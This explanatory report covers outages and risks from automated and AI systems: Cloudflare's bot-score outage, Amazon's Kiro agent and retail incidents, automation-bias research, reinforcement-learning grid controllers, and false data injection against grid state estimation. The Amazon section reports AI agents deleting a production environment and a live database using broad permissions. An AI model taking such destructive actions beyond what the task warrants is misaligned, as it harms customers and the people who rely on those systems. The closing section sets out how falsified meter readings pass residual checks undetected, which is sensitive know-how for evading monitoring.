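Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of its proxy, FL, to a new one, FL2. Both versions received the oversized file, but only FL2 stopped with an error. FL kept passing traffic and gave every request a bot score of zero, which marks the request as automated.

The wrong scores made no difference to websites without rules that used them. A website that used them to block bots would have turned away large numbers of real people. Its owner would have seen no crash or error message from Cloudflare, only a filter that appeared to be working and had found many bots. The same defect therefore caused a visible failure in FL2 and a silent one in FL. Cloudflare's chart of the outage counts server errors, so it doesn't measure the harm from wrong scores, and Prince does not say how many websites they affected.

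A score of zero is easier to notice than the opposite mistake because people who cannot open a website tend to complain. If FL had marked every request as human, bots would have passed freely, and site owners might have learned of it only from the damage.

### How much of this was specific to AI

FL2 failed before the model could score anything, and FL's scores of zero came from a module that could not load its data. There is no sign that the model had become bad at recognising bots. Retraining the model or testing its accuracy more thoroughly would not have prevented either failure.

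The weakness was in the pipeline that supplied the model with data. Cloudflare tries new code on employees' traffic first, then on free customers, then on growing shares of the rest, and it can undo the release automatically if something looks wrong. The feature file could change the behaviour of the same machines just as much, but it was released without these checks. Cloudflare treated it as configuration (settings that control how software behaves), and configuration changes reached the whole network within seconds.

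A very similar failure had already happened in software, without involving a machine-learned component. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it released new patterns for recognising attacks, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). According to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*, more than 8 million Windows computers got stuck restarting repeatedly.

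According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a type of pattern introduced in February 2024 had 21 fields, but the program that used it supplied only 20 values. Every earlier pattern had a wildcard in field 21, which matches anything, so the program did not need the missing value. One of the July patterns did require it. The program read memory past the end of its list, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's validator for new patterns was also built on the assumption that there would be 21 values. The company's tests used wildcards in field 21 as well, so they never triggered the error.

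| | Cloudflare, November 2025 | CrowdStrike, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| New data | An automatically generated list of features for a model | Patterns that engineers had created |
| Mismatch | More than 200 features, with room for 200 | 21 fields, with 20 values |
| Result | The proxy stopped on an error it could not handle | Windows crashed after an invalid memory read |
| Scale | Most of Cloudflare's core traffic | More than 8 million computers |
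| Recovery | Most traffic flowed again after about three hours | About 99% of the affected software was online after ten days |

CrowdStrike's product also contains AI models, but the company describes the patterns as separate from them. Its case is good evidence that this kind of defect can occur without AI. The difference in recovery time probably comes from where the program ran. Cloudflare could replace the file from a central point, whereas a computer that keeps restarting has little chance to download a correction.

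AI still made the Cloudflare failure more likely in one respect. A model that has to keep up with attackers needs fresh data all the time, and no engineer can read a new file every five minutes. CrowdStrike also has to update quickly, so this pressure comes from the attackers as much as from machine learning. But a learned component's behaviour depends more on data than ordinary software's does, so a company that tests only its code carefully will leave more of that behaviour unchecked.

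### Releasing model data in stages

Both companies chose staged release as the remedy, in which new data goes to a few machines first and spreads only if they stay healthy. CrowdStrike now sends new patterns to successively larger groups, and customers can choose when and where to install them. Cloudflare built a system called Snapstone, which packages a configuration change, releases it gradually while monitoring the network's health, and reverses it if the measurements worsen.

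Staging delays updates. If a feature file spends five minutes on 1% of machines and another five on 10%, most machines get it ten minutes late, which gives a new kind of bot ten more minutes to get through. But a file that crashes the proxy then affects only 1% of traffic for a few minutes. In its 2025 plan, Cloudflare said that near-instant changes are often useful but "rarely necessary".

Crashes are easy to detect at the 1% stage, but wrong scores are harder because the monitor has to compare machines that have the new file with similar machines that still have the old one. Suppose the old file marks 30% of 10,000 requests as bots and the new one marks 33% of another 10,000. The difference is almost certainly real, because chance alone would produce a gap of more than 1.3 percentage points only about one time in twenty. But the comparison doesn't show whether the new file catches more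 bots or mistakes more people for bots. Checking that requires a sample of requests whose true origin is known, and such samples are hard to get for bots that imitate people.

Cloudflare has also changed how the proxy handles an unusable file. According to Cloudflare, the proxy would now keep the last good file or, if there were none, let traffic through without a reliable score. This is sensible for most websites, though an attacker who found a way to break the bot detector could get past it by doing so. Other changes include backup access to 18 important internal services, which more than 200 employees practised using in April 2026, and a rulebook that bans the shortcut behind the FL2 crash. AI reviewers check all code against the rulebook, and code they flag needs additional review by a person.

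### The outages that followed

Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December 2025, 17 days after the first and before the changes were ready. Its engineers were protecting customers against a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. They released the main update gradually, but it was incompatible with an internal testing tool, so they switched the tool off through the system that reaches every machine within seconds. This activated a bug that had been in the old proxy for years. According to Cloudflare (2025), websites that accounted for 28% of its web traffic failed for about 25 minutes. FL2 kept working this time, so having two versions of the proxy in use limited the harm on both occasions, although Cloudflare had not planned it as a safeguard.

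In February 2026 the improvement programme itself caused an outage. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes new software meant to replace the risky manual removal of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to announce. The software was supposed to request only the addresses awaiting deletion, but it left a value blank, so the server returned all addresses and the software began deleting them.

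The program gradually withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks of addresses in 50 minutes before an engineer shut it down. At that pace, withdrawing all of them would have taken more than three hours, so the gradual approach spared most customers. The engineer had to intervene because the planned automatic brake did not exist yet. The system for quickly restoring an earlier state did not exist yet either. Cloudflare gives the duration as 6 hours and 7 minutes, though its timeline, from 17:56 to 23:03, comes to an hour less.

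Cloudflare announced on 1 May, in *Code Orange* (2026), that the programme was complete. The company says that a repeat of the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it. No publicly reported outage since then has tested this claim.

A hardware fault in Dallas in June caused errors for 20 minutes and stayed local, but a fault in one city's hardware is a different problem from a bad file sent to every city. The same weekend, a defect in some websites' security certificates recurred two days after Cloudflare had fixed an earlier case, according to Tech Times' *Cloudflare Outage* (2026). That is a poor result for a programme meant to stop known mistakes from recurring, although it affected only some sites.

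On 26 November 2026, Cloudflare's dashboard partly failed while websites and their protection kept working, according to outages.live's *Cloudflare Dashboard and Cloudflare API service issues* (2026). In 2025 they had failed together when a failure in the proxy spread to the dashboard. The 2026 fault started in the dashboard, so it doesn't show whether a proxy failure could still spread there.

Even if no similar outage has happened since May, that would be weak evidence that the changes work. Prince wrote that no other outage in more than six years had stopped most of Cloudflare's core traffic. If such outages happen about once in six years, the chance of getting through the seven months since May without one is e^(−7/72), or about 91%, even if the changes had no effect. Cloudflare could test the changes better by deliberately releasing an oversized feature file to a small group of machines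 and publishing how far it spread.

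## Operator error: permissions at Amazon and supervision in control rooms

Cloudflare's February outage came from a cleanup program that could delete far more addresses than its designers intended. An AI agent can cause similar trouble and is harder to predict because it chooses its own steps as it works. It also often has all the permissions of the person who started it.

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, reportedly let an AI agent called Kiro change a live system, and customers lost a billing tool for 13 hours. Amazon blames user error. In March 2026, its retail website failed several times in one week, once after an engineer followed bad advice from an AI tool. These failures affected cloud and retail services rather than physical control systems, but people who supervise physical equipment also have to decide whether to accept what software proposes. Psychologists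 have studied for more than forty years how well people do this.

### Two accounts of the Kiro incident

The Financial Times broke the story in February 2026, and Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. The fullest summary of the newspaper's report is in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*.

| | The Financial Times' sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
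| Kiro's part | The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment" | It was "a coincidence" that AI tools were involved |
| Cause | Engineers let the agent make the changes, and nobody else had to approve them | A misconfigured role gave the engineer "broader permissions than expected" |
| Extent | Customers lost a system for 13 hours | A "brief" event hit one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions |
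| Second incident | Another outage involved a different AI tool, Amazon Q Developer | It did not affect AWS |

The accounts overlap a good deal. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that the agent had deleted anything. In its rebuttal, Amazon called the interruption brief but gave no duration. An AWS spokesperson told GeekWire that the second incident took place elsewhere in Amazon, so the two sides disagree more about where it happened than about whether it did.

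The harm was small. Cost Explorer helps customers track their AWS spending, the affected region was in mainland China, and Amazon says no customer contacted it about the interruption. A far worse AWS outage in October 2025 lasted 15 hours and affected many other companies' services, including Snapchat and Venmo. Amazon traced it to a defect in software that automates its own operations, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The Kiro incident matters mainly because the same arrangement could exist around a more important system.

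### How an agent gets a person's permissions

Amazon has not published a technical account of the incident. But AWS has published general guidance on how agents obtain access, and with the Financial Times' report it suggests a likely sequence:

1. An engineer signs in to the cloud under a role, which is a named set of permissions. This makes credentials available on the engineer's computer.
2. The role is often broader than any single task requires. Employers accept this because they rely on a person to recognise a production system (one that customers are using) and to think before deleting it.
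3. The engineer starts a coding agent on the same computer and lets it use those credentials. The cloud now treats the agent's requests as the engineer's own.
4. The agent works out a plan. Deleting a broken environment and rebuilding it from stored instructions is a common repair in cloud computing, and often a good one if nobody is using the environment.
5. The access system checks whether the role may delete the environment. It may, so the deletion goes ahead. The system has no way to judge whether deletion is wise.

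A second person should have to approve the deletion first. The Financial Times reports that the engineers in both incidents did not need this approval, although AWS would normally require it. Because the engineer could change the system alone, the agent could too, without bypassing a check.

A check by a second person is easily missed when it is only a custom. A person who knows the custom asks a colleague before making a change, but an agent won't unless somebody has told it to. The check is much stronger if no single account can make the change, because the access system then blocks it until a second person approves. Even then, a company can lose the benefit without noticing if an agent writes the change and an engineer approves it, because only one person has looked at it.

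Amazon also says that Kiro "requests authorisation before taking any action" by default, but Kiro's documentation describes exceptions. Kiro's *Security considerations* says the command-line version reads files without asking and lets users switch off all confirmation prompts, though it warns them not to do so in production. Kiro's *Autopilot* says the version built into a code editor defaults to a mode that changes code with little intervention. Editing code is different from deleting a live system, however, and the settings may have changed since December. It is still not public whether the engineer gave approval when Kiro asked or had switched the prompts off, which would have let Kiro act alone.

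AWS's main remedy is to give each agent a role of its own. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* rates the risk of not doing so as high, partly because investigators reading the logs of a shared role can't tell the agent's actions from the person's. A security team can also attach a permission boundary, which sets a maximum:

Effective permissions = permissions in the role ∩ permissions in the boundary

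The symbol ∩ means "in both". If the role allows reading, writing and deleting, and the boundary allows reading and writing, the agent can read and write but cannot delete, even if it concludes that deleting is best. AWS also labels requests that arrive through its own connectors for agents, so a company can forbid an agent to do something that the engineer using it may still do by hand. Commands that the agent runs directly from the command line lack these labels, so this control works only if agents have to use the connectors.

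Narrow permissions help less when the agent needs a dangerous permission to do its job. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the programmer Alexey Grigorev asked Anthropic's Claude Code to update a website. A mistake in setting up his new laptop made the live system look safe to delete. The agent needed permission to delete things because its task included removing duplicates, and it erased a database with years of course material. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS. A backup that the agent's role could not change or delete would have been a better safeguard here than a shorter list of permissions. Attackers can also mislead an agent on purpose, which makes both protected backups and narrow permissions more valuable.

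### The retail failures of March 2026

Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). For two of them, NDTV gives figures that Business Insider found in internal documents. On 2 March shoppers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, and Amazon recorded about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. The AI assistant Q was partly responsible. On 5 March shoppers could not check out or see account details and prices for about six hours, and Amazon lost 6.3 million orders. The failure followed a change released without the formal documentation and approval process.

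Amazon replied that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools, and none had involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki page. This was probably the 2 March failure, since it is the one for which the documents mention Q. If so, and if the figures are right, the change that skipped approval led to about fifty times as many lost orders as the bad advice.

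Here the AI only gave advice, and a person made the change. An engineer who opens an old wiki page can usually see when it was last edited, and may notice that it mentions systems that no longer exist. A tool that turns the page into an answer can leave out those clues. Outdated pages are common in large companies, but the tool may have made this one harder to recognise. Showing the source and its date beside each answer would restore some of the clues for engineers who check them.

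The larger dispute is whether AI contributed to a pattern of incidents. An early version of an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but somebody removed the reference before the meeting where managers were to discuss it. The Financial Times saw both versions. Amazon may have been hiding an embarrassing finding, or somebody may have checked the claim and found it wrong. A briefing note also mentioned new uses of generative AI for which "best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established", according to PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code*. The warning would be sensible even if AI had caused only one incident.

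Reports of what Amazon did next also conflict. PC Gamer says that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. According to NDTV, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge, announced a 90-day reset for about 335 critical systems, during which two people must review every change. This rule would fit Amazon's denial, because it applies whether or not the engineer used AI. It would also be better than a rule that covers only AI-assisted changes, since the most costly known failure of the week apparently had nothing to do with AI.

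### Whether "user error" rules out "AI error"

If the Financial Times' account of the December outage is right, it happened because a role had too many permissions, there was no second approval, and the agent, Kiro, chose to delete the environment. Changing any one of these would probably have prevented it. A narrower role would have blocked the deletion, and a more cautious plan would have avoided the outage even with the same role. "User error" and "AI error" each describe part of the cause, so the two explanations are compatible.

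Amazon's best argument is that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or by hand. That is true, but AWS's own guidance gives reasons to expect it more often with an AI agent. AWS tells customers that broad permissions are tolerable for people because people exercise judgement, and that an agent with the same permissions operates "without that judgment at machine speed". An agent can send thousands of requests in seconds, whereas a person deleting things by hand has more time to notice a mistake.

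Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. A fair test would compare how often agents and people cause harm when they have similar permissions and do similar work. If one in 1,000 changes by people causes harm, Amazon would need about 23,000 changes by each group to have a good chance of detecting that agents cause harm twice as often. Amazon is large enough that it probably makes that many, but it has published no such comparison.

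It is also unclear who the "user" was. The engineer who ran Kiro had more permissions than expected, which suggests that someone else may have set up the role. Under Kiro's documentation, customers are responsible for everything Kiro does, but that doesn't establish what caused a mistake. Amazon has a stake in the wording because it sells Kiro and, according to Engadget, set a goal of 80% weekly use among its own staff. The Financial Times' sources are anonymous, so readers can't judge what they saw or what they stood to gain.

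Amazon's explanation of the wiki incident includes both kinds of error. The tool gave inaccurate advice, an engineer acted on it, and the company's systems allowed the mistake to have "broader impact than it should have". The last part is perhaps the most useful to an operator, since people and AI tools will both keep making mistakes.

### When review becomes a formality

After the December incident, AWS made peer review mandatory for production access. How well this works depends on how carefully people read the changes. If an engineer and a reviewer each independently miss 10% of dangerous changes, together they miss 1%. If both start approving half of all changes without reading them, each misses 55% and together they miss about 30%, even though the same approvals are still recorded.

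Programmers show signs of such a drift. One Amazon engineer told Nolan that people were becoming so reliant on AI that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether". In a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-scanning software, 96% did not trust AI code to be correct, yet only 48% always checked it before committing it, according to TechTarget. SonarSource profits from this worry, and developers may sensibly skip the check for trivial code, but distrust alone is evidently not enough to make them always check.

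### Bainbridge's argument

Control room operators faced this problem long before programmers did. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of an operator's work can make the remaining part harder. Designers automate the tasks they understand well enough to specify and leave the rest to the operator, who then has to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

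Bainbridge thought people were poorly suited to do either. Experiments had already shown that even motivated people struggle to keep watching for rare events after about half an hour. Taking over requires manual skill and a detailed knowledge of the process, and both fade without use. Operators also usually take over when something is wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

For example, suppose operators at a plant correct a process by hand 50 times a year, until a new controller takes over all but the two most unusual cases. After ten years, an operator who started when the controller was installed has handled 20 cases, while a predecessor would have handled 500, most of them easy enough to learn from. The plant may run better than ever during those years. Bainbridge noted that the first automated plants relied on operators who had learned their skills by hand, and that later generations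 would not have that experience.

She also saw a problem with asking people to approve a computer's decisions. If the computer decides faster than the operator can, or weighs more information, the operator can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. This applies to some extent to the staff who review SMART's routing suggestions at the FAA, and to Waymo's remote workers, who had to answer a car's question from what they could see at a distance.

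Bainbridge's argument did not rest on measurements, but later evidence on skills mostly supports it, with an important qualification. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand had held up fairly well despite little practice. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. This is worrying for control rooms, because much of an operator's work consists of similar mental tasks.

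The clearest recent evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after doctors there began using AI that marks suspicious growths. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study wasn't randomised, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could explain part of the fall. If the AI caused it, it did so within months.

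### Experiments with right and wrong advice

In the standard experiment, people work with a decision aid that is usually right, and the researchers then make it fail. *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005) tested experienced air traffic controllers this way. The controllers watched simulated traffic in which pilots chose their own routes, and had to spot pairs of aircraft that would come too close to each other. The aid pointed out these conflicts in advance.

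When the aid was reliable, it improved the controllers' performance and reduced their workload. In a second experiment, it failed to point out one conflict, and controllers detected that conflict less often with the aid than without it. Eye-tracking linked the misses to fewer looks at the radar display, which suggests that controllers had partly handed over the search for conflicts to the aid. This is reasonable when the aid is reliable, but it makes controllers more likely to miss a conflict that the aid also misses.

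An automated aid can also give wrong advice. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) asked 24 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system, a process-control task with tanks, valves and sensors. An automatic aid diagnosed faults and recommended repairs, and the students could open displays to check its diagnosis. Many checked less than they needed to. When the aid finally gave a false diagnosis, a minority of the students followed it, and they tended to be those who had checked least.

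In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch found that operators sometimes followed an aid's false diagnosis even after opening the displays that contradicted it. Some seem to have discounted the contrary readings, and others to have looked at them without registering them. A log of which screens an operator opened is therefore weak evidence that the operator properly checked the diagnosis.

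The same experiments compared aids with different amounts of authority. All of them improved performance and reduced workload while the aids were working. The tendency to follow bad advice appeared at every level of authority, but only operators with the most automated aid had difficulty returning to manual work when it was gone, much as Bainbridge's argument would suggest. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) later combined 18 experiments and found that more automation generally helped in routine operation but made its failures harder to handle. This trade-off became worse once the software went from analysing information to choosing actions.

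Whether an aid helps overall depends on how often it is right and how much its mistakes cost. Suppose an operator alone makes the right decision 80% of the time, which rises to 95% with correct advice and falls to 50% with wrong advice. Correct advice gains 15 percentage points and wrong advice loses 30. The aid is worth having if its accuracy is above

30 / (15 + 30) = 67%

An aid that is right 90% of the time brings the operator's accuracy to 90.5%. But the aid is unlikely to be equally accurate in every situation. If it is right only half the time during rare emergencies, the operator's accuracy in those emergencies is 72.5% with the aid, compared with 80% alone. The yearly average could still look excellent, because emergencies are a tiny part of it.

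These experiments predate current AI, and the researchers decided when the aids would fail. They are evidence of how people respond to advice, whatever its source. They may understate the problem in a real control room, where an operator might see no failure for years, while a student in a laboratory meets one within hours. However, professionals know the plant better and face more serious consequences if they make a mistake. Language models add a complication because they can give fluent reasons for a wrong recommendation.

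### What training and explanations achieve

Just warning operators that an aid may be wrong does little to reduce over-reliance. Bahner and colleagues told all their students that the aid could fail, but let only half of them experience failures during training. That half later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. A control room could similarly have the aid give a few false recommendations in its simulator, as long as the operators know that it might.

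Explanations have been more disappointing as a way to help operators tell good recommendations from bad ones. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge the tone of reviews and answer logic questions with help from an AI, and found that explanations made them more likely to accept its answer whether it was right or wrong. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments on people working with AI and found that explanations made no significant difference to performance. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

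Few of those experiments took place in settings like a control room, where an explanation may be more useful because an expert can compare it with the plant's instruments. An operator can check a claim like "Pressure is rising in tank 3 because valve 7 is closed" in seconds, but usually can't do the same with a list of the factors that influenced a model.

Asking people to think before they see the AI's advice works better than ordinary explanations of it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this on people choosing healthier ingredients for meals, using designs that made them decide first, wait for the AI's answer or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but people liked them less, especially the ones that helped most. An operator planning tomorrow's pumping has time to write down an estimate before opening the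 forecast, but one facing fifty alarms does not, so the method suits planning better than emergencies.

Operators still need practice. Bainbridge suggested that they control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or train on a simulator if that was impractical. Manual periods reduce efficiency somewhat and carry a small risk, but they reveal whether the manual procedure still works. Simulators let operators practise handling faults too dangerous to create in a real plant, but they cannot include faults that nobody has thought of. For these, Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies as well as specific responses. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, in which people rarely need to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

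## Wrong predictions and false measurements in power grids

Simulator practice helps operators who already know that something is wrong, but trouble in a grid control room may start with an incorrect number that looks plausible. Grid operators can't see most of the system they run, so they rely on predictions of demand and on measurements from thousands of sites.

Most grids store little energy compared with what they deliver, so generators have to produce almost exactly what customers use at every moment. The frequency of the alternating current drops below its normal value (60 hertz in North America) if they produce too little and rises above it if they produce too much. Generators disconnect themselves when the frequency gets too far from normal, which can turn a shortage into a blackout.

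### From a forecast to a reserve

Some large power stations take many hours to start, so the operator has to decide the day before which ones to run. A typical schedule takes shape like this:

1. The operator forecasts demand for each hour of the next day, mainly from the weather forecast, the calendar and past demand.
2. It forecasts wind and solar output and subtracts that from demand. Other plants have to supply the rest.
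3. It chooses the cheapest combination of plants that can do this without overloading any lines. It also arranges a reserve, made up of plants and batteries that can produce more at short notice.
4. During the day it updates the forecasts and adjusts the plants every few minutes. Automatic controls deal with the changes in between.

A solar forecast that is 1,000 MW too high has the same effect as a demand forecast that is 1,000 MW too low, because in both cases other plants have to supply the extra 1,000 MW.

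In the following illustration, with invented numbers, demand is 50,000 MW and the operator holds 2,500 MW in reserve.

| Situation | Extra power needed | Reserve left |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day, demand 2% above forecast | 1,000 MW | 1,500 MW |
| Same, and a 1,200 MW plant fails | 2,200 MW | 300 MW |
| Unfamiliar weather, demand 6% above forecast | 3,000 MW | None, 500 MW short |
| Same, and a 1,200 MW plant fails | 4,200 MW | None, 1,700 MW short |

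An operator who is 500 MW short can try to buy power from neighbouring grids or pay large customers to use less. If that isn't enough, the operator has to cut power to some districts.

The risk that demand will far exceed the forecast grows much faster than the typical forecast error. If forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1,000 MW, demand exceeds the forecast by more than 2,500 MW in about 0.6% of hours. If the standard deviation triples, the share rises to about 20%.

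The unfamiliar weather is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Suppose a model was trained only on winters down to −5 °C, in which each degree of cooling added 400 MW of demand. At −15 °C many heat pumps switch on electric resistance heaters, which use far more power for the same warmth. Demand then rises by more than 400 MW per degree, so the forecast is too low, and the model gives no warning of the error.

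The shift can also be gradual. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) uses the term "AI model drift" when a model becomes less accurate over time because it receives data unlike its training data. For example, a model trained on data from years when few homes had solar panels will overestimate how much power homes draw from the grid at noon once panels are common.

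A forecast can fail on a rare day and still have a low average error for the year. An error of 2% on 364 days and 6% on one day averages 2.01%.

Before the severe Texas freeze of February 2021, ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, had assumed a peak of 67,208 MW in the extreme-demand case of its winter assessment. It later estimated that demand would have reached 76,819 MW, 14% more, if it had not cut customers off. The assumption came from planners rather than a learned model, but it failed for a similar reason, since the cold went beyond what they had allowed for. Supply was the bigger problem. The cold disabled power plants and gas wells, and at the worst point ERCOT had to disconnect 20,000 MW of demand. A perfect demand forecast would have given more warning but would not have prevented the blackouts.

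### Learned controllers in simulated grids

Forecasts only inform decisions, but researchers are also developing controllers that decide how to route power through the grid. Most of these controllers use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and gradually favours those that earn a higher reward.

Power divides among routes according to how strongly each one opposes the flow. Suppose 300 MW travels from a wind farm to a city over two lines, and one line opposes the flow half as much as the other. That line carries 200 MW and the other carries 100 MW. If each can safely carry 180 MW, the first is overloaded even though together they could carry 360 MW. The operator can pay a plant near the city to produce more, which is expensive, or rearrange the connections inside a substation so that the power takes different routes. Rearranging costs very little, but a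 simulated grid with only 36 substations and 59 lines has about 1.88 × 10^21 possible arrangements, according to *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021).

The main test of such controllers is Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), a series of competitions that ran from 2019 to 2023. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 edition, which the French grid operator RTE helped to organise. Each agent, a program that controls the simulated grid, had to keep every customer supplied for a week, in five-minute steps. Lines that stayed overloaded for too long disconnected automatically, which could overload others. The agent could test an action on the current state of the grid before taking it, but could not see future demand or faults.

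There were two tracks. In the robustness track, a simulated opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. In the adaptability track, the share of renewable energy varied. Participants could train their agents on five energy mixes, with 10% to 30% renewables, but did not know which mixes the test would use.

An agent scored 0 on a scenario if it did no better than an agent that never acted, 80 if it kept the power on all week, and up to 100 if it also cut operating costs further. A team from the Chinese company Baidu won both tracks, averaging 59.26 for robustness and 51.06 for adaptability over 24 scenarios each. Nobody earned any points for cutting costs, so the practical maximum was 80.

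There were nine robustness scenarios that no agent finished, nearly all of them in winter, when demand was high. There were also seven adaptability scenarios that no agent finished. All seven had 27% or 32% renewables, whereas each scenario at 17% or 22% was finished by at least one agent. The 32% mix was slightly outside the training range, so distribution shift may have contributed. But 27% was inside the range, and a grid with more variable supply is harder to run even without distribution shift. Some scenarios may have been impossible for any controller.

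Learning was also only one reason for the best results. The runner-up in the adaptability track scored 49.32 without reinforcement learning, using a program that simulated 200 promising actions in a fixed order. Every top-ten team simulated actions before choosing one. Marot and colleagues write that the teams "did not totally trust" decisions from reinforcement learning alone.

Practice against disturbances seems to help AI agents control power grids. *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (2020) compared agents that had faced an opponent that cut power lines with a leading agent from an earlier contest without an opponent. The agents that had faced the opponent did better both with and without attacks. But the agents being compared came from different teams, so the opponent may not explain the whole difference.

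The opponents in these contests were fairly mild. In the 2021 competition, the opponent cut one line at a time, for two to eight hours (*Learning to run a power network with trust*, 2021), while a real storm or attacker can take out several at once. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning* replaced the random opponent with one that learned which lines to cut, and found that several of the top agents from 2020 were vulnerable to it.

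Scores have improved since, mostly on grids much smaller than real transmission networks, which have thousands of nodes. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) adapted AlphaZero, a method famous for playing chess and Go that searches through possible sequences of moves. On average, their best agent kept a grid with 14 substations running for 98.43% of a four-week period, compared with 91.8% for a strong rival method that doesn't plan ahead and 10.5% for an agent that did nothing. The simplest reward, which only registered whether the grid had survived, worked better than rewards that combined several goals. These figures are averages of each method's peak performance over four training runs, so they somewhat overstate typical performance.

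An agent that controls a power grid can look more reliable when measured by time steps survived than by episodes completed. In *A Comparative Study of Graph Representations for GNN-Based Power Grid Control* (2026), the best agent survived 99.3% of time steps but finished only 96.7% of its test episodes, so it failed in about one episode in thirty.

Other results from 2026 are less impressive. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) trained simpler models to imitate a neural network. The simpler models finished 59 of 100 three-week episodes, compared with 37 for the original. Over about 472,800 five-minute steps, they failed 41 times, or once every 40 days of simulated operation. They also allowed some temporary overloads while earning high rewards. On a larger grid with more than 73,000 possible actions, the new method in *Physics Informed Reinforcement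 Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) needed little computation but did not perform as well as an existing specialised method. In 2025, Marchesini and colleagues tested standard learning methods on a new benchmark, *RL2Grid*, and concluded that real grids would need new algorithms.

None of these studies put an agent in charge of a live grid. A failure every 40 days would be unacceptable there, but the test scenarios are harder than ordinary operation, so this rate doesn't predict how often an agent would fail in practice. Marot and colleagues envisage AI assistants that recommend actions to human operators. That seems realistic for now, since an operator can reject a bad recommendation and protective limits can block a dangerous action. Before taking full control, an agent would at least have to run for long periods alongside operators on a real network, without its choices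 being carried out, so that engineers could compare them with the operators' decisions.

### False measurements that pass the test

The L2RPN agents also had an advantage over real operators because they saw the complete and correct state of the simulated grid. A control centre has to estimate the state from meters that are slightly inaccurate and sometimes broken. Programs then use this estimate to check for overloaded lines and schedule power plants.

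In a common simplified model, the meter readings *z* depend on the state *x* as follows:

*z* = *Hx* + *e*

Here *x* lists the voltage angles at the substations, which determine how much power flows between them. *H* is a table of numbers that describes how the lines connect and how strongly they oppose the flow, and *e* is the measurement error. The grid has more meters than unknown angles, so the computer can look for the state that fits all the readings best. With equally accurate meters, the best fit is

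*x̂* = *Kz*, where *K* = (*H*ᵀ*H*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ, so that *KH* is the identity matrix (it leaves any vector unchanged).

The computer then calculates the residual, *z* − *Hx̂*, which is the difference between the actual readings and the readings expected from the estimate. A large residual suggests that a meter is faulty.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, found a way around this test. An attacker picks any change *c* in the state and adds *a* = *Hc* to the readings. Two lines of algebra give the result:

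New estimate: *K*(*z* + *Hc*) = *x̂* + *c*

New residual: (*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*

The estimated state has moved by *c*, but the residual is exactly what it was before the attack.

A small example makes this less abstract. Three substations, A, B and C, form a triangle with a meter on each line. Choose units so that the flow in megawatts equals the difference between the angles at the two ends, and set the angle at A to zero. If the angle at B is 100 and the angle at C is 40, the meters read:

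| | B to A | C to A | B to C | Estimated angles (B, C) | Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True readings | 100 | 40 | 60 | 100, 40 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Attacker changes one meter | 130 | 40 | 60 | 120, 50 | 10, −10, −10 |
| Attacker changes two meters | 130 | 40 | 90 | 130, 40 | 0, 0, 0 |

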